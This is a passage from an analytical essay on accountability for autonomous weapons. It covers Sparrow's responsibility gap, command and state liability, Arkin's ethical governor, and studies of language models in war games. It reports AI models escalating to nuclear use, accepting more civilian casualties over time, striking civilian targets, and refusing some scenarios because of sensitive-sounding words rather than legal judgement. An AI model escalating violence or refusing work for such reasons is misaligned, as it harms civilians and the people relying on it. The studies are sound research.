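5. The machine cannot answer for them, because nobody can punish it.
6. There are no other candidates.
7. Armies therefore may not use fully autonomous weapons.

Sparrow defends the opening premise in two ways. First, he argues that an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin and leaves their families unable to learn who killed them and why. He later developed this idea of respect into a separate argument that does not depend on blame. Second, he argues that courts cannot deter war crimes if they cannot identify the criminals. Ordinary accidents don't violate the requirement that someone be answerable, because Sparrow objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to answer for the dead. He counts anti-personnel mines among these weapons.

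The programmers may have done nothing wrong. If they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, the army took on that risk by using it. A machine that learns from experience may also make choices its programmers could not have predicted. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander looks like a better candidate for blame, though Sparrow thinks punishing him becomes less fair the more freely the machine chooses its targets. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells will miss, and he answers for the people they kill. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for a weapon that is merely inaccurate, but he thinks a machine that really chooses its targets is more than an inaccurate gun.

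An army could lock up or scrap the machine, but Sparrow doubts that this would punish it, because punishment has to make the offender suffer, and in a way that would trouble us if we later found that the offender was innocent. If engineers built a machine that could suffer like that, it would be a person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a human soldier.

Sparrow compares the robot to a child soldier. A child can decide whom to shoot, so the adult who gave him the gun does not fully control what happens. But the child is too young to understand what he is doing well enough to deserve punishment. A child assassin might find the right victim more often than a bomb dropped from a great height, so the problem is not reliability. Sparrow expects that, for the foreseeable future, intelligent weapons will also act too independently for their commanders to control them, without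 understanding enough to take the blame themselves.

### How few machines the argument covers

None of the guns on the road is a machine of this kind. Even the sentry gun that a soldier switches on and leaves unattended only applies a target description that a person chose. If it shoots a man with his hands up, that is because its software cannot recognise surrender, and whoever put it there could have found that out. Sparrow says that existing weapons that guide themselves to a target raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, stress that his category is narrow, because the machine must be sophisticated enough to choose its own ends but not enough to feel pain.

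More recent writers say the same about weapons that armies might actually buy. *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (Wood, 2024) argues that, despite the hype about autonomy, one or more people will almost always be obviously responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for its consequences.

Sparrow predicted in 2007 that armies would promise to keep a person in the loop and then drop the promise, because battles would become too fast for people and enemies would attack the radio links. The Patriot's automatic mode and the Ukrainian drones that finish an attack without a signal partly support his prediction. He also noticed that keeping a person in the loop does not solve everything. A pilot who fires because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile relies on a judgement he did not make, much like an officer who approves a name from Lavender's list.

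### Whether a commander can answer for the machine

The comparison with child soldiers may support the opposite conclusion. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, consider the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries. They find that the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are clearly to blame for the killings those children carried out. Anyone who gives a child a rifle knows that the child lacks the judgement to use it.

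Simpson and Müller accept that gaps in responsibility exist. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in England abducted and murdered a toddler, James Bulger. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen the murder, Simpson and Müller say, nobody was fully responsible for it. A commander who sends out an armed machine differs from the parents because she knows that it may kill. If nobody can predict its choices, she knows that too. Its unpredictability is then the main reason to blame her for using it, although Sparrow treats it as her excuse.

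Sparrow could reply that the commander still lacks control over the particular killing. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that she does have the control that blame requires, provided she had a real choice about whether to send the weapon. That seems right, but control isn't enough for blame. A dispatcher who sends out a delivery driver also has some control over whether he hits a cyclist, but we don't blame her unless she had reason to expect it. Himmelreich deliberately sets aside the question of what the commander knew, which is the source of most of the difficulty.

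Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* answers Sparrow with a case that involved no machines. In Iraq in 2006, the American soldier Steven Green and several comrades left their post, raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl, and killed her parents and her six-year-old sister. The army had enlisted Green despite a criminal record. He had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and he listed this as his only interest on a mental-health form. Green received a life sentence. Schieman argues that his superiors were also to blame, because they left him armed despite overwhelming evidence that he could not be relied on to spare civilians.

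By the same reasoning, a commander has to find out what her machines cannot do and keep them out of situations that require it. Schieman's example is Captor, an American naval mine of the late 1970s that launched a homing torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. The navy could not prevent every error, but it chose where and when to lay the mines and could keep them away from busy shipping lanes.

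This covers the careless commander well. It is harder to apply to a commander who tested the machine thoroughly, used it only where the tests justified it, and then learned that it had bombed prisoners. Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to punish her. Schieman replies that command has always been a heavy burden and that, if this is unfair, "so much the worse for fairness". This reply is the weakest part of his case, because Green's superiors ignored warnings and this commander had none.

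Champagne and Tonkens try to remove the unfairness through consent. Before an army could use such machines, a general or a president would have to sign what they call a "blank check", publicly accepting blame and punishment for whatever the machines do. If nobody is willing to sign, the army may not use them. A ship's captain already accepts something similar when she takes command, because she answers for her officers' conduct even if she did nothing to cause it. Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse the weapons, and they suspect that asking officers whether they would sign might be enough to stop development of the weapons.

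Sparrow's wording leaves room for this. He says respect for an enemy requires that "someone should accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible" for killing him. But a person can agree to take someone else's punishment without taking on the guilt. A man who volunteers to serve his brother's prison sentence for theft does not become the thief. The signature is most useful before anything goes wrong, because it gives a powerful person a strong reason to insist on testing. It works only if the signatory expects to be punished, and a president who controls the prosecutors might sign without that fear.

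### Punishing the robot

Almost everyone in this debate agrees with Sparrow that punishing a machine makes no sense. The philosopher Zac Cogley disagrees in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*. He argues that a robot that works among people will need to learn from their criticism, as people do, and so will need what he calls "machine guilt", an internal state that registers a wrong and its seriousness and changes the robot's later choices. This state need not be painful or conscious. With it, a robot could recognise that it had done wrong and tell people it was changing, which Cogley thinks is enough for it to deserve blame within the area it was built for.

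He concedes that an act that cannot harm the robot may not count as punishment in the strict sense. But he says that if we punish people to deter, to educate or to express condemnation, disabling a robot could serve the same purposes. If the only thing missing would be the offender's suffering, we should ask whether we were right to want that suffering.

Some evidence suggests that people would accept this. In a 2012 experiment that Cogley describes, a robot called Robovie judged a game in which participants searched for objects, and wrongly told the winners that they had lost. Afterwards 65 percent of them held the robot at least partly accountable, while nobody held a vending machine accountable for its mistakes. Experimenters were controlling Robovie, which most participants did not realise. This shows that people will blame a machine when they cannot see the real decision-makers. That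 is a reason for caution, because a government might satisfy the public by putting a robot on trial while the officer who sent it kept her job.

"Machine guilt" also looks more like repair than punishment. If engineers can correct the fault directly, formally punishing the robot first makes no difference to how it later behaves. Cogley admits that designers might make punishment unnecessary. Correcting the fault would help the next people who try to surrender, but it would not give the families of the dead soldiers anyone to hold to account.

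### Deaths that nobody is to blame for

Simpson and Müller's more radical reply is to accept that robots will sometimes kill people without anyone being to blame, and to deny that this makes it wrong to use them. They compare armed robots to bridges. Engineers build a bridge to withstand a certain load and certain weather. If a once-in-300-years flood sweeps it away, nobody is to blame for the deaths, because a stronger bridge would have taken money that people needed more elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability a "tolerance level". But a driver who breaks the bridge with an overloaded lorry is to blame, and so is a builder whose bridge breaks because he put too much sand in the concrete. Simpson and Müller would likewise blame officers who use a robot outside its approved conditions and manufacturers who build it badly.

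They set two conditions on the tolerance level for a robot. The risk to civilians must be lower than it would be with an all-human army, and as low as the technology allows.

A policy that lowers the expected number of deaths can still be unjust. If 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, 40 of them will die on average. One policy reduces the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million of them but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. The expected deaths fall to 11 (one in the large group and ten in the small one), but a million people now face five times their original risk for the sake of the others. A different policy removes the risk for 10 million people and halves it for the other 10 million. Ten people will die on average, and everybody is safer than before. Simpson and Müller say that replacing soldiers with robots could be like the second policy, because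 the soldiers would no longer face any risk and enemy civilians would face less than before.

The comparison holds only if the risk falls for every civilian. Software might halve the danger to most civilians but triple it for men who carry tools that look like rifles. Using robots would then resemble the policy that sacrifices a million people. The number of attacks also matters. If each robot attack is half as dangerous to civilians but the army attacks three times as often, the civilians' overall risk rises by 50 percent.

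Cogley objects that the reasoning behind the bridge comparison would also excuse people who are to blame. If an army trains a battalion so well that it commits fewer crimes than any before it, and one of its soldiers then murders a prisoner, the battalion's good record does not excuse him. The objection is fair for machines that make their own moral choices, and Cogley agrees that the comparison works for simpler ones.

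In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) rejects the claim that armies may use robots if the robots kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters cannot defend himself by pointing out that others kill three. Sparrow also rejects the argument that civilians would choose the robots if asked. An invader who offers people a choice between robots and badly trained teenagers with rifles is coercing them, so their answer doesn't give him permission to use the robots.

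That is a good reply to an invader, but it is an objection to the invasion, whichever weapon he uses. The comparison with the negligent soldier is less convincing. A commander who carefully picks the weapon least likely to hit civilians has not harmed them deliberately or negligently if it hits some anyway. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) goes further and argues that a commander who sticks with a slower or less discriminating human process, when a rigorously constrained AI system would spare more people, accepts avoidable deaths to keep her own conscience clear. If machines did turn out to be safer, few of the people at risk would want armies to follow Sparrow's rule, because it would require letting more people die so that somebody could answer for each death.

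### What the law can reach

A court would look for a person who broke a particular rule, without having to decide whether the aircraft is a moral agent. The rules differ in how much that person must have known.

For most war crimes, the International Criminal Court requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if he means to cause it or knows that it will occur in the ordinary course of events, and the court's judges have generally held that recklessness is not enough. But the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, though not negligence, as a basis for guilt when it convicted General Stanislav Galić in 2003 over the siege of Sarajevo. Under either standard, an officer who programs a machine to bomb prisoners is guilty of murder, as he would be with any other weapon. An officer who knows that the machine failed to recognise white flags in tests, and still uses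 it near people who may surrender, is reckless, and whether that is a crime may depend on which court tries him.

A commander who uses a weapon repeatedly could come close to knowing that it will attack surrendering soldiers, even if the risk on each mission is small. If the risk is 1 percent per mission, the chance of at least one such attack in 300 missions is about 95 percent. No court has yet had to decide whether a commander who has seen those figures "knows" that such an attack will happen.

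National law can go further. American military law punishes negligent dereliction of duty and negligent homicide. But it still can't punish a commander who was careful, and most people probably wouldn't want it to.

Command responsibility makes superiors answer for crimes they failed to prevent or punish. It gained prominence when an American military commission condemned the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for his troops' atrocities in the Philippines. Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which Schieman quotes, superiors are liable for failing to take all feasible measures to stop a subordinate's breach if they knew of it or had information from which they should have concluded it was happening.

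Human Rights Watch argued in "Mind the Gap" (2015) that this rule fits machines badly because it presupposes a subordinate who commits a crime, and a robot can't commit one. A commander may also be unable to foresee the attack or stop it in time, and she can't punish the machine afterwards. Her inability to punish it matters least, since she can ground it. After the first wrongful attack she also has the kind of information the rule describes, so the rule is hardest to apply to the first attack. A treaty could close much of the gap by making it an offence to field a weapon without adequate testing, or to keep using one after a known failure.

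States are responsible for what their armed forces do, generally without proof that a particular official had a guilty mind, so replacing a pilot with a machine changes little. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians who died on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. The families got the money because Iran had taken the case to the International Court of Justice. Families usually cannot bring such a case themselves, and in 2012 the same court ruled that Italy had to respect Germany's immunity from lawsuits in Italian courts, even over Nazi war crimes. A payment by a state also does not establish which people were at fault.

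Suing the manufacturer is no easier, at least in America. Relatives of some of the passengers on Flight 655 sued the government and the companies that had built Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case because the law shields both from claims that arise out of combat. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court had already protected contractors that build equipment to reasonably precise, government-approved specifications and warn the government of the dangers they know about. If a machine's behaviour changed after delivery, the parties would also argue over whether the fault was there when the company sold it.

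The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed another route in "War Torts" (2016). A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation without a criminal conviction. She would make states pay for serious violations of the laws of war by autonomous weapons, even if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. In 2022 she extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks and from ordinary weapons. Compensation would help families who now get nothing and give armies a financial reason to buy safer machines. But it would not condemn anyone, and a rich state might treat the payments as a running cost. States would also have to agree to the scheme, and those that bomb most often have the least reason to agree.

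### Who answered for Kunduz and Kabul

Arguments about the responsibility gap often assume that when people do the killing, someone is punished for it. Courts do sometimes convict the killers in deliberate atrocities like Green's, but punishment for mistaken air strikes is much rarer.

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew was looking for a different building, which American forces believed the Taliban held. The charity had given the military the hospital's coordinates days earlier. About a minute before firing, the crew sent those coordinates to their headquarters as the target. The hospital was on the headquarters' list of protected sites, but nobody there noticed the match. The charity phoned American officers during the attack, which lasted about half an hour.

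The American military's investigation found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the laws of war. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general. It removed some from their posts and gave others reprimands, counselling or retraining, but prosecuted nobody. General Joseph Votel, who presented the findings in April 2016, said the term "war crime" is normally reserved for intentional acts. Under the standard in the Galić case, recklessness could also have been enough for a war crime. The military offered $6,000 for each person killed.

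The US military punished nobody for its drone strike on an aid worker's car in Kabul in August 2021. An Air Force inspector general found mistakes, including confirmation bias, but no violation of the law. In December the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted his commanders' advice not to discipline anyone. The same month, The New York Times published more than 1,300 of the military's assessments of reported civilian deaths, mostly from air strikes in Iraq and Syria. None included a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action.

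None of this amounts to a responsibility gap in Sparrow's sense. A gap exists only if nobody failed in a duty they could have carried out. In Kunduz, the staff at headquarters had both the coordinates and the list, and their job was to compare them. It is harder to say the same of any one person in Kabul, but investigators knew who had watched the car, who had interpreted the video and who had approved the strike. An army that knows who made a mistake and decides not to punish them would probably not punish the people who set up a machine either.

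When an air strike is a mistake, replacing the crew with software removes less accountability than "Mind the Gap" implies, because there was little to begin with. Much more would be lost in the case of a deliberate atrocity. If a machine chose to bomb prisoners for reasons of its own, there would be no one like Green to put on trial. But that machine does not exist yet, and existing autonomous weapons kill surrendering people because somebody used them where they could not distinguish people who were surrendering from people who were still fighting.

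Such weapons could still make blame easier to avoid in practice. They add data suppliers, programmers and testers to the people involved in each killing, and each can say another is responsible, as Palantir did after Minab. Good records would help, and a machine can keep better ones than a frightened crew, as the tapes from the Vincennes showed. But good records don't guarantee that anyone will be punished. The military had hours of video of the Kabul aid worker's last day, and it disciplined no one for killing him.

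## Arkin's robot soldier: whether machines would use force with more restraint

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks armies could prevent many unlawful killings by using armed robots in place of soldiers. In 2008 he told The New York Times his hypothesis was that "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can". A year later, in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, he proposed software to make a robot obey the laws of war. He accepts that such a robot may sometimes break those laws, but his standard is that it should do so less often than soldiers in comparable circumstances, ideally without doing its job any worse.

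### Why a robot might hold fire

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), gives six reasons for optimism. The best known is that a robot need not protect itself. At a checkpoint, it can wait until a suspicious driver shoots, while a soldier who waited that long might die. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors than people and combine information faster. Robots need not feel the fear, anger and frustration that lead to crimes, or suffer from the "scenario fulfillment" that Navy experts blamed for the false report aboard the Vincennes. A robot in a squad could also report any crimes it records, which might deter the soldiers from committing them.

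Half of these reasons do not require an autonomous weapon. The operator of a remote-controlled gun can also hold fire safely, as in Ukraine and Dallas, and can use the same sensors. A robot that records soldiers' conduct doesn't need a gun. The case for letting the machine choose targets therefore rests on its speed and its freedom from emotion and human bias.

But emotions also stop people from killing. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, once had a clear shot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers. He did not fire, because the man seemed too much like himself. Arkin cites a claim by the US Army historian S.L.A. Marshall that only 15 percent of the soldiers he interviewed after Second World War battles had fired at the enemy, though 80 percent had the chance. Historians have since seriously questioned Marshall's figures. But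 if the figures are even partly right, a robot that obeyed the law better than soldiers do would still kill more people, because it would fire whenever its rules called for it and so kill many lawful targets whom soldiers would have spared.

A calm machine also does not prevent crimes that begin with commanders. Arkin's list of reasons why people kill civilians in war includes ethnic cleansing, revenge and punishing a population. He says such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence and will probably remain so. Even if he is right, a government that wants to punish a village can still program a robot to attack it.

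### The ethical governor

Arkin named his software after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine's speed within safe limits. The robot's ordinary control software proposes an attack, and the governor, which sits between that software and the weapon, lets the attack through or blocks it. It works in five steps:

1. It turns information from sensors, maps and orders into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is close to a hospital". The robot must also have identified the target with enough certainty. People set that threshold before the mission.
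2. It checks the attack against a list of prohibitions. Some are permanent and come from the laws of war, and others come from the orders for that mission. If a single prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
3. It looks for an obligation, meaning an order that requires the attack, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". If there is none, it blocks the attack even if the attack would be lawful.
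4. It estimates the harm. It starts with the most effective weapon, tries each position from which that weapon could destroy the target, and keeps the position that does the least damage. If the damage is still too great for a target of that importance, it tries a less effective weapon.
5. If no weapon passes, it blocks the attack and tells the operator why.

In symbols, the robot may fire only if

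λ ≥ τ, F = 0, O ≥ 1 and H ≤ L(n)

λ is how certain the robot is of its identification, and τ is the threshold. F is the number of prohibitions the attack would break, and O is the number of orders that require it. H is the expected harm, and L(n) is the most harm the governor allows for a target of importance n, on a scale from 1 to 5. At level 1 it allows no civilian harm, at level 2 "low" harm, at levels 3 and 4 "medium" harm, and at level 5 "high" harm.

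The third step makes the governor stricter than the law. A soldier may usually decide for himself whether to shoot a lawful target, but the robot needs an order that covers the case.

### A convoy, a hospital and a taxi

Arkin's team demonstrated the governor with a simulated drone that carried four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. The drone found an enemy convoy in its kill zone, with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and an occupied taxi to the south. The team gave targets in the area an importance of 2, so the governor could accept only low civilian harm.

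Attacking the convoy itself breaks no prohibition, and an order requires attacks on convoys, so the governor chooses a weapon. It starts with the bomb, which has a 90 percent chance of destroying a small convoy. Releasing it from one position would damage the hospital, which is prohibited. The governor also rules out positions that would damage the apartment building, because too many people live there. It then finds a position that leaves both buildings undamaged but may kill the people in the taxi, and it permits the attack.

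The passengers may die because the programmers rated harm to a taxi's occupants as "low". No rule of war sets such a rating. The governor also stops at the first weapon whose harm is acceptable, so it never compares the bomb with the missiles. By the team's figures, a Hellfire missile has only a 20 percent chance of destroying the convoy, but it endangers civilians only within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb. If the missiles' results are independent, the chance that at least one of the four succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 percent. A careful officer might well accept that lower chance to spare the taxi, and the duty of precaution might require it.

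In another test, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocks the attack because it treats the cemetery as a cultural landmark. In Afghanistan in 2006, American officers also decided not to strike when a drone filmed about 190 suspected Taliban fighters at a funeral. A person can apply such a rule as well as a machine can. But if a machine never makes exceptions, the enemy can learn where it is safe to assemble.

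All of this took place in simulation, with invented figures for the weapons and for acceptable harm. The convoy had already been identified to the simulated drone as an enemy convoy. Arkin's team called it a major assumption that robots would one day identify targets accurately enough. In the tests the team described, no robot fired a real weapon under the governor's control.

The team also built a program to advise operators on their responsibility before a mission. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) discusses the consequences of letting an operator override the governor. The robot would then be only as restrained as the person controlling it, but if no override existed, a fault in the governor could leave soldiers without help in an emergency.

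Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that people in his position submit a project to the Pentagon and get "little or no feedback". His group later adapted the idea to health care, where a small robot would intervene if the relationship between a Parkinson's patient and a caregiver began to break down. In a 2017 chapter for the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), Arkin wrote that battlefield use of this kind of research was probably "a decade or two away".

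### How American troops in Iraq behaved

Arkin's main evidence that soldiers fall short is *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), a report by the US Army surgeon general's office. The advisory team worked from 28 August to 3 October 2006 at the request of the commanding general in Iraq, according to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008). It surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, as the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported.

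About 10 percent admitted that they had mistreated noncombatants, which meant hitting or kicking someone or damaging property when it was not necessary. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to admit this as those with low levels. Seventeen percent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Soldiers and Marines differed on several other questions that Arkin quotes:

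| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

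According to HuffPost, officials chose the units that had seen the most combat, so these figures do not describe American troops in general. Those who "did not agree" may include some who were unsure. But troops have reason to hide misconduct even in an anonymous survey, so the true rate of mistreatment could be higher than 10 percent.

The Army took a more favourable view. In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, the Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, said that troops had angry thoughts but did not act on them, and she credited their leaders and training. However, 10 percent admitted mistreating people or property, which suggests that some did act on such thoughts.

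The survey supports Arkin's claim that anger and misconduct go together. It does not show how often these troops wrongly shot someone, which is the rate a robot would have to beat. We can't tell whether a sentry gun would fire on a prisoner from the fact that it will never kick one.

Arkin also says that ethical robots would suit narrow, well-defined situations in wars between states, and that he does not expect them to be used against insurgents in the short term. But his main evidence about how human soldiers behave comes from a war against insurgents, who hid among civilians and wore no uniforms. Soldiers might behave better in the simpler situations he has in mind for robots.

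Human soldiers can also improve. During a later deployment in Iraq, the Army showed soldiers in one infantry brigade film clips about ethical problems and had their leaders discuss them. Between surveys before and after the training, the share who reported needless damage to property fell from 13.6 to 5.0 percent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36 to 59 percent. The surveys had no untrained group for comparison, so something else may have caused part of the change, and the training may have taught soldiers which answers the Army wanted. Still, a few hours of discussion cost far less than a new kind of robot, and a fair comparison would be between the robot and well-trained soldiers.

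### What no rule supplies

Noel Sharkey, a British professor of artificial intelligence and robotics, wants a ban on robots that select and attack targets by themselves. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he argues that such robots cannot follow the rules of distinction and proportionality, because both require judgement that nobody knows how to program.

A robot's sensors may detect a human being, but they reveal little about whether that person is a fighter, a civilian or a wounded soldier. Even with better sensors, the programmer would need a definition of a civilian that a computer can apply, and the law provides none. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians only as people who are not combatants. Soldiers rely on common sense about what people are doing and why. Sharkey suspects that no computer will ever match them at this, though he admits he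 could be wrong.

Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to find the weapon and aim point that do the least harm once somebody has decided to attack. American forces already had software for this, nicknamed "bugsplat". If one bomb would kill all 200 children in a school near the target and another would kill only 50, software can recommend the second. The hard problem is to decide whether the target is worth the lives of 50 children, and he thinks only an accountable commander can do that.

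The convoy example illustrates his point. Searching for a release position, as the governor does, is the easy problem. Its programmers had already decided the hard question of how much harm is acceptable, without knowing who would be in the taxi or what the convoy was carrying.

The governor's prototype contained a program that applied logical rules to facts, so Sharkey is less fair when he calls the governor "merely a suggestion" with no means of drawing inferences. But he is right that the prototype depended on other systems, which did not yet exist, to supply those facts.

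Sharkey also objects to Arkin's vocabulary. In *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013), he and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman discuss Arkin's proposal that a robot should have a variable called "guilt", which rises whenever a person tells the robot it has done wrong. Once the variable passes a limit, the robot stops firing. Sharkey and Suchman compare this to a thermostat and say "weapons disabler" would be a more neutral name. A weapon that shuts down after repeated mistakes could be very useful, but calling the variable "guilt" is dangerous because a politician may believe the machine understands what it did.

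In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin responds to those who want a ban by arguing that a robot does not need a person's full moral abilities. It only has to do better than soldiers in the limited situations where an army uses it. He calls his own work "baby-steps" and says profound problems remain, including how to recognize people who are surrendering or wounded. But he sees no fundamental scientific barrier, noting that people have built supersonic aircraft and space stations. He expects success "not soon and not easily", and supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards.

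Arkin's reply works best where difficult decisions rarely arise. If an army uses a robot only against warships in empty sea, common sense about civilians matters much less. When families live near the target, somebody has to weigh their lives, and a commander who can see who is there will do that much better than a table officers filled in weeks earlier. The comparison with supersonic flight is also weak, because engineers can measure an aircraft's speed, but lawyers disagree about what counts as excessive harm.

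### Language models in war games

Arkin and Sharkey were arguing about software whose rules people write by hand. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text instead, which changes part of the argument. A model can read about a farmer with a spade and explain why he is not a target, without anyone having to define "civilian" for it. However, researchers can't directly read the rules it follows, so they have to test how much restraint it shows.

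*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, offers the most direct comparison with people. Teams of national security experts (107 people in the study's first version, 214 in the final one) played a game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China, with two moves and 21 possible actions. The researchers then had OpenAI language models, including GPT-4, simulate such teams in the same scenario.

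The models' choices matched the experts' on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest. How aggressive the models were depended on which one the researchers used and whether they asked it for a decision directly or first had it write out a discussion among the players. The simulated players hardly engaged with one another. In the final version, describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their actions.

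This result counts against using these models in place of human advisers. It does not show whether the models or the experts used force more lawfully, because the researchers treated the experts' choices as the standard, and experts can be wrong. Both the models and the scenario are also very different from a gun on a road.

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested only models in "Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" (2024). In each game, a single model ran eight imaginary countries for two simulated weeks, choosing actions that could range from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and a few launched nuclear weapons. The worst, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, once justified a nuclear strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it." These models are now several generations old,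 so the study is mainly of historical interest.

Newer models are not obviously more restrained. In "AI Arms and Influence" (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn a model assessed its opponent, sent a public signal and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 percent of the games at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. No model ever surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands. GPT-5.2 was usually cautious in games with no fixed end, but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

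The results suggest that Arkin's point about emotion is incomplete. Fear may make a soldier at a checkpoint shoot too soon, but fear of nuclear war has probably helped stop leaders from starting one. A model has no family in the target area, and even if it is calm, it may treat a nuclear strike as just another move.

These launches, however, happened only in games. A model may write "launch" because its training data includes many novels and war games in which somebody launches, or because it recognises a game and plays to win. People also do things in games that they would never do in life. Payne did not have people play the same game, so his results cannot show that people would have done better. All three studies concern leaders who choose a strategy, whereas Arkin's robot has a narrow mission and a list of prohibited actions. The results are a reason to keep such models away from decisions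 about war and peace, but they are weak evidence of how a robot guarding a road would behave.

### Testing models on the laws of war

Two recent studies come closer to Arkin's question because they test whether models choose lawful targets. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) put GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 through 90 simulated crises across three regions and recorded how often they chose civilian targets and how many civilian deaths they would accept. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90.

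The average number of civilian casualties the models would accept rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the later ones. Anger or exhaustion might explain such a change in soldiers, but the models had neither, so removing emotion from a weapon's holder does not guarantee restraint throughout a long fight. Perhaps the models were continuing a story in which the violence had been getting worse.

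*WARBENCH* (2026) tested a wider range of models on 136 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest legal compliance score, 92 percent, while Llama-3.2-3B, a small model suited to running on a device in the field, scored 31 percent. The gap matters for robots because a drone that has lost its link cannot reach a large model in a data centre, so it may have to rely on a small one when nobody can supervise it.

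Models also sometimes refused to take part in a scenario, but their refusals were unrelated to how well they obeyed the law when they took part. No model refused any scenario set in the post-Soviet region, although the violence there was as severe as elsewhere. This suggests that some refusals were reactions to a place or word that sounded sensitive rather than legal judgements.

The best model's 8 percent shortfall cannot be meaningfully compared with the 10 percent of American troops who admitted mistreating noncombatants. Those troops did something wrong at least once during months of war, and many of them may have handled hundreds of other encounters well. The model's figure comes from its answers to scenarios that researchers wrote to be difficult. No army has published a fair test, which would give soldiers and machines the same live pictures, orders and time to decide, and count how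 often each fired on someone they should have spared.

Written scenarios also don't test the problem Sharkey raised about sensors, because a scenario can state that a building is a school, whereas a weapon has to identify it from sensor data. Claude Opus 5.5, a later model from the same company as the one that led WARBENCH, did worst in the tests with satellite photographs of the school in Minab.

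Arkin's governor might still be useful as a check on a language model, because a fixed prohibition does not weaken as a fight drags on. The violations in WARBENCH roughly indicate how much it could prevent. Attacks on protected sites made up 27 percent of them and restricted weapons 11 percent. Software could block many of these with an accurate map and a list of banned weapons. Disproportionate force made up 38 percent and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19 percent, and these are mostly cases in which Sharkey says no rule can replace judgement. Errors in the map would also limit the governor. If it had relied on the American military's records, it would have allowed the missile strike at Minab, because the records did not show that the building was a school.

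## The same air strike by a pilot or a machine: public judgement and the argument from dignity

Many people would object to letting a machine decide whom to kill even if it obeyed the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do. Some philosophers defend this reaction by appealing to the victim's dignity. But when researchers ask about particular machines, people are less hostile than the phrase "killer robots" suggests.

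*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) reports three survey studies about a missile strike that would hit a terrorist compound but might kill a child. Cancelling the strike would protect the child but risk a terrorist attack. Participants read versions of the story that differed only in who made the decision, which was a human drone pilot in some and an autonomous drone or an artificial intelligence in others. They said what the decider should do and how much blame it deserved for what it did.

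Only 72 percent of participants were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, and only 51 percent about the drone, perhaps because a drone sounds more like a vehicle than something that makes decisions. Those who did judge the machines held them to the same standard as the pilot. More than 80 percent said that the pilot or machine should launch the missile.

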